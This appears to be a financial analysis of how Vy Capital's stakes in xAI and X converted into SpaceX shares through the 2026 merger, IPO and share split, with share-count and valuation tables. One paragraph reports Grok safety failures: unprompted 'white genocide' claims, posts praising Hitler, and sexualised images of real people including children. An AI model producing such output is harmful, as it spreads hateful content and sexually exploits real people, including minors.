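xAI sold two more series of preferred shares after it merged with X. Series D cost $36.56 a share in 2025, slightly more than the $33.80 or so that the merger implied. Series E cost $75.46, more than twice as much, and investors signed the purchase agreement for it on 19 December 2025. At that price a Series B share was worth 6.3 times what xAI had charged for it in 2024, and a Series C share 3.5 times. Six weeks later SpaceX bought xAI, and Vy's xAI shares became SpaceX shares.

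### Spending, Colossus 2 and Grok

xAI spent most heavily on data centres. SpaceX's accounts put capital spending on AI at $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. It then reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $15.8 billion in the second, the latter figure from Fortune (2026). Those six months cost $23.5 billion, or 1.8 times the $13 billion that SpaceX's share counts and prices give for Series B ($7 billion) and Series C ($6 billion) together.

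SpaceX says that the first part of Colossus 2 was running in 91 days, compared with 122 for the original Colossus. It also says that the two sites together provide about one gigawatt of computing power. In June 2026 the company was training Grok 5 there. SpaceX (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 in July with its second-quarter results.

SpaceX also rents computing power to a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the two sites, more than three times the number in Colossus when it opened. After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the income is not guaranteed for the full three years. At the full rate, the payments come to $15 billion a year, slightly less than SpaceX spent on AI equipment in the second quarter.

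Grok has had several serious safety failures. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a faulty update. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and xAI restricted the feature while regulators in several countries investigated. Investors who objected could not have forced a change by voting, since Musk controlled xAI.

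### The terms of the SpaceX purchase

SpaceX and xAI signed their agreement on 31 January 2026 and set the closing for 2 February. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. The ratio comes from dividing two prices in the agreement. xAI staff could take $75.46 in cash for each eligible share, and SpaceX valued its own shares at $526.59 when it withheld some to cover staff taxes.

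The $75.46 share price was the same as in the Series E round, so xAI's newest investors neither gained nor lost on paper. Investors who had agreed to buy Series E shares but had not completed the purchase could still pay the agreed price and receive SpaceX shares instead.

Preferred and common shares converted at the same ratio, so Vy lost the first claim on xAI's money that came with its Series B and C shares. The loss mattered little, because that claim was worth $11.97 per Series B share and SpaceX was paying $75.46 per share. Voting rights determined which class of SpaceX shares an investor received. Holders of xAI's low-vote shares received Class A shares, with one vote each, and holders of its high-vote shares received Class B shares, with ten votes each.

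SpaceX's directors approved the purchase unanimously. xAI had a "sole director", presumably Musk, who declared the deal fair to its shareholders and recommended that they approve it. If Musk was that director, xAI had no disinterested directors to form a committee, so Nevada's protection for controlling owners would not have applied.

Vy had one way to refuse the SpaceX shares. Under Nevada law, an investor who had not consented to the merger could demand the fair value of its xAI shares in cash. But Vy would have had to agree on that value with the company or settle it through a legal process, and it would have missed the later rise in SpaceX's price.

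### What the xAI shares became

SpaceX split its shares five for one on 4 May 2026, so the 0.1433 shares became 0.7165. It then sold shares to the public in June at $135 each. For an investor who had put $100 million into Series B, the conversion works as follows:

- $100 million at $11.97 a share bought 8.354 million xAI shares.
- At 0.1433 each, these became 1.197 million SpaceX shares.
- The split turned those into 5.986 million shares.
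- At $135 each, they were worth $808 million.

The same calculation for the other series gives:

| Series | Price per xAI share | SpaceX shares per $100 million invested | Value at $135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $11.97 | 5.99 million | $808 million |
| C | $21.65 | 3.31 million | $447 million |
| D | $36.56 | 1.96 million | $265 million |
| E | $75.46 | 0.95 million | $128 million |

AMD's Series C investment provides a check on these figures. Webull reports that in August 2026 AMD disclosed a SpaceX stake worth $565.5 million. According to the table, $100 million of Series C became 3.31 million SpaceX shares, which were also worth $565.5 million at the 30 June price of $170.86, so AMD almost certainly invested exactly $100 million in that round.

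Each X Holdings share from Vy's Twitter investment became 2.776 xAI Holdings shares, which then became 1.989 SpaceX shares. Vy's estimated 21 million xAI Holdings shares therefore became about 15 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.0 billion at the offering price. That is 2.9 times the $700 million Vy had promised in 2022. In March 2025, the investment had only just broken even. The Series B investment returned 8.1 times the original amount in two years.

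### Vy's SpaceX shares

After SpaceX listed, Vy had to disclose its holding, because US rules require large investment managers to report their listed shares every quarter on Form 13F. Vy's form for 30 June 2026 shows 271.8 million Class A shares in SpaceX, worth $46.4 billion, or 98.9% of the $47.0 billion of shares it reported. Most of the rest was in the chip maker Cerebras. Arkolith's *VY Capital Management Co. Ltd* (2026), a summary of the firm's filings, dates the form to 18 August.

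Stanciuc reports that Vy's total assets grew from $27 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in June. SpaceX's share price explains most of the growth. The February merger valued a SpaceX share at $105.32, adjusted for the split. Vy's 271.8 million shares would have been worth $28.6 billion at that price, almost $18 billion less than at the end of June.

Stanciuc also ranks Vy as SpaceX's fifth-largest shareholder, and the other holdings on record support this. Musk is first by a wide margin. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is second with about 550 million shares, calculated from the value given in Entrepreneur India's *Alphabet’s SpaceX Investment Grows Hits USD 94 Bn*. Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor Equity Partners, is third. He controls 4% of SpaceX through various funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026), or roughly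 500 million shares before the offering. Fidelity is fourth with 302.6 million, according to the Entrepreneur India article. Vy comes next, well ahead of the investment firm Gigafund, which has 171.8 million.

### What the 3.4% figure measures

Press reports put Vy's stake in SpaceX at about 3.4%, worth about $40 billion. These figures are inconsistent if the percentage refers to the whole company, because SpaceX was worth around $2 trillion at the time and 3.4% of that is $68 billion.

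The 3.4% is almost certainly Vy's stake in the Class A stock alone. Vy's 271.8 million shares are 3.4% of the 8.09 billion SpaceX shares that Google Finance listed on 13 October 2026. Google Finance's market value for the company implies about 13.6 billion shares, so the lower number must leave out Class B.

The number of Class A shares has changed since the offering, which changes the percentage. The table compares SpaceX's June counts, which assume the underwriters bought no extra shares, with those in its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

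| | After the offering | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 7.38 billion | 8.25 billion |
| Class B shares | 5.70 billion | 5.33 billion |
| **Vy's part of Class A** | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| **Vy's part of all shares** | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| **Vy's part of all votes** | 0.42% | 0.44% |

The number of Class A shares rose past the level that gives 3.4% at some point between June and October. Part of the increase came from holders converting Class B shares into Class A, since the number of Class B shares fell by about 361 million. SpaceX must have issued most of the remaining 505 million or so. It had said in June that it might issue shares to its underwriters and use shares to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar.

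The 2% figure is more useful for most purposes, because Class A and Class B shares are both part of the company's value. It is also the figure to compare with Gracias's 4%.

### Votes and influence

Vy has even less influence over SpaceX than a 2% stake would normally give it. SpaceX estimated that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, and Musk owned 91.6% of the Class B shares.

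An investor without many votes can still have influence, most obviously through a board seat. Gracias has a seat on SpaceX's board, but Stanciuc doesn't mention one for Vy. Tamas has invested in Musk's companies for ten years and may still have influence with him, but share counts don't show whether he does.

### Why the xAI part cannot be separated

Vy now holds one block of identical SpaceX shares. It bought some directly, starting in 2016, and received others in exchange for its stakes in xAI and X. A manager must report the number and value of its shares on Form 13F, but not when or how it got them, or what they cost.

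This does not matter for some investors. AMD's stake is consistent with a single purchase in Series C, and Nvidia's 122.8 million SpaceX shares reportedly all come from its investment in xAI. But Vy had been buying SpaceX shares for years before xAI existed, and it has not published how many it held before February 2026 or how much it invested in xAI.

The share of Vy's holding that came from xAI and X can still be estimated roughly. The Twitter investment accounts for an estimated 15 million shares, or 5.5% of the holding. If Vy had also matched Kingdom Holding's 2024 investment of $400 million in each round, it would have received another 37 million shares. Together these would make up 19% of the holding, and the other 81% would have come from direct purchases of SpaceX. This suggests that xAI and X contributed a minor part of the holding, though one worth billions of dollars.

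That estimate could be badly wrong if Vy also bought xAI shares in Series D or E, from other investors, or in the 2023 Series A, when they cost $1.00 each. Each $1 million invested in Series A became 716,500 SpaceX shares, worth about $97 million at the offering price, so even a small purchase in that round would have grown very large.

Vy may own more than 271.8 million SpaceX shares, because its Form 13F lists only Class A shares, the class that trades on the stock exchange. Series A shares carried ten votes each at xAI, so their holders presumably received SpaceX Class B shares. Any Class B shares that Vy owns would add to the total and raise its share of the votes considerably.

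By these estimates, Vy probably did better in February 2026 if SpaceX paid a low price for xAI. Not counting the shares that came from xAI and X, Vy probably owned between 2% and 2.5% of SpaceX before the purchase, and its Twitter investment had given it less than 1% of xAI. A high price for xAI therefore cost Vy more on its SpaceX shares than it gained on its xAI shares, unless it had bought roughly another 1.5% of xAI in the funding rounds, about what Kingdom Holding's $800 million bought. In the 2025 merger, Vy had probably benefited from a high price for X.

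### Changes in value since June

SpaceX's share price has moved a great deal since the listing. Fortune reported that it peaked at $211 within days and had fallen by about half by early August, to well below the offering price. Ehsan (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio*, gives prices for several later and earlier dates. If Vy kept all its shares, they were worth:

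| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 271.8 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first day of trading | $160.95 | $43.7 billion |
| 30 June | $170.86 | $46.4 billion |
| Early August | about $105 | about $29 billion |
| 30 September | $150.86 | $41.0 billion |
| 17 November | $141.70 | $38.5 billion |

The holding lost and then regained more than $10 billion in value within one summer. At the November price, it was worth about $8 billion less than on the June form, even if Vy had sold no shares.

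Vy may have sold some shares since then. Condon (2026) reported that restrictions on sales by some insiders began to ease on 6 August, when more than 900 million shares became available for trading, with further releases to follow over several months. It is unclear which releases included Vy's shares. Managers had until mid-November to file their forms for 30 September, but the June count appears to be the latest public one for Vy.

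Vy says it holds companies for decades, but its filings show that it sometimes exits investments. Arkolith lists only one other Form 13F from Vy since early 2018. That form, for September 2024, listed a single holding worth $474.4 million, evidently the social network Reddit. By June 2026 Vy had disposed of about 7.2 million Reddit shares, which it may have sold or distributed to its own investors, and kept around 2,500.

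Selling the SpaceX stake quickly would be much harder. The stake equals about three days of average trading volume in SpaceX shares, based on Google Finance data, and selling it all at once would probably push the price down. Vy may also have to exchange its shares again, since SpaceX disclosed in its third-quarter report that it was evaluating a possible combination with Tesla.
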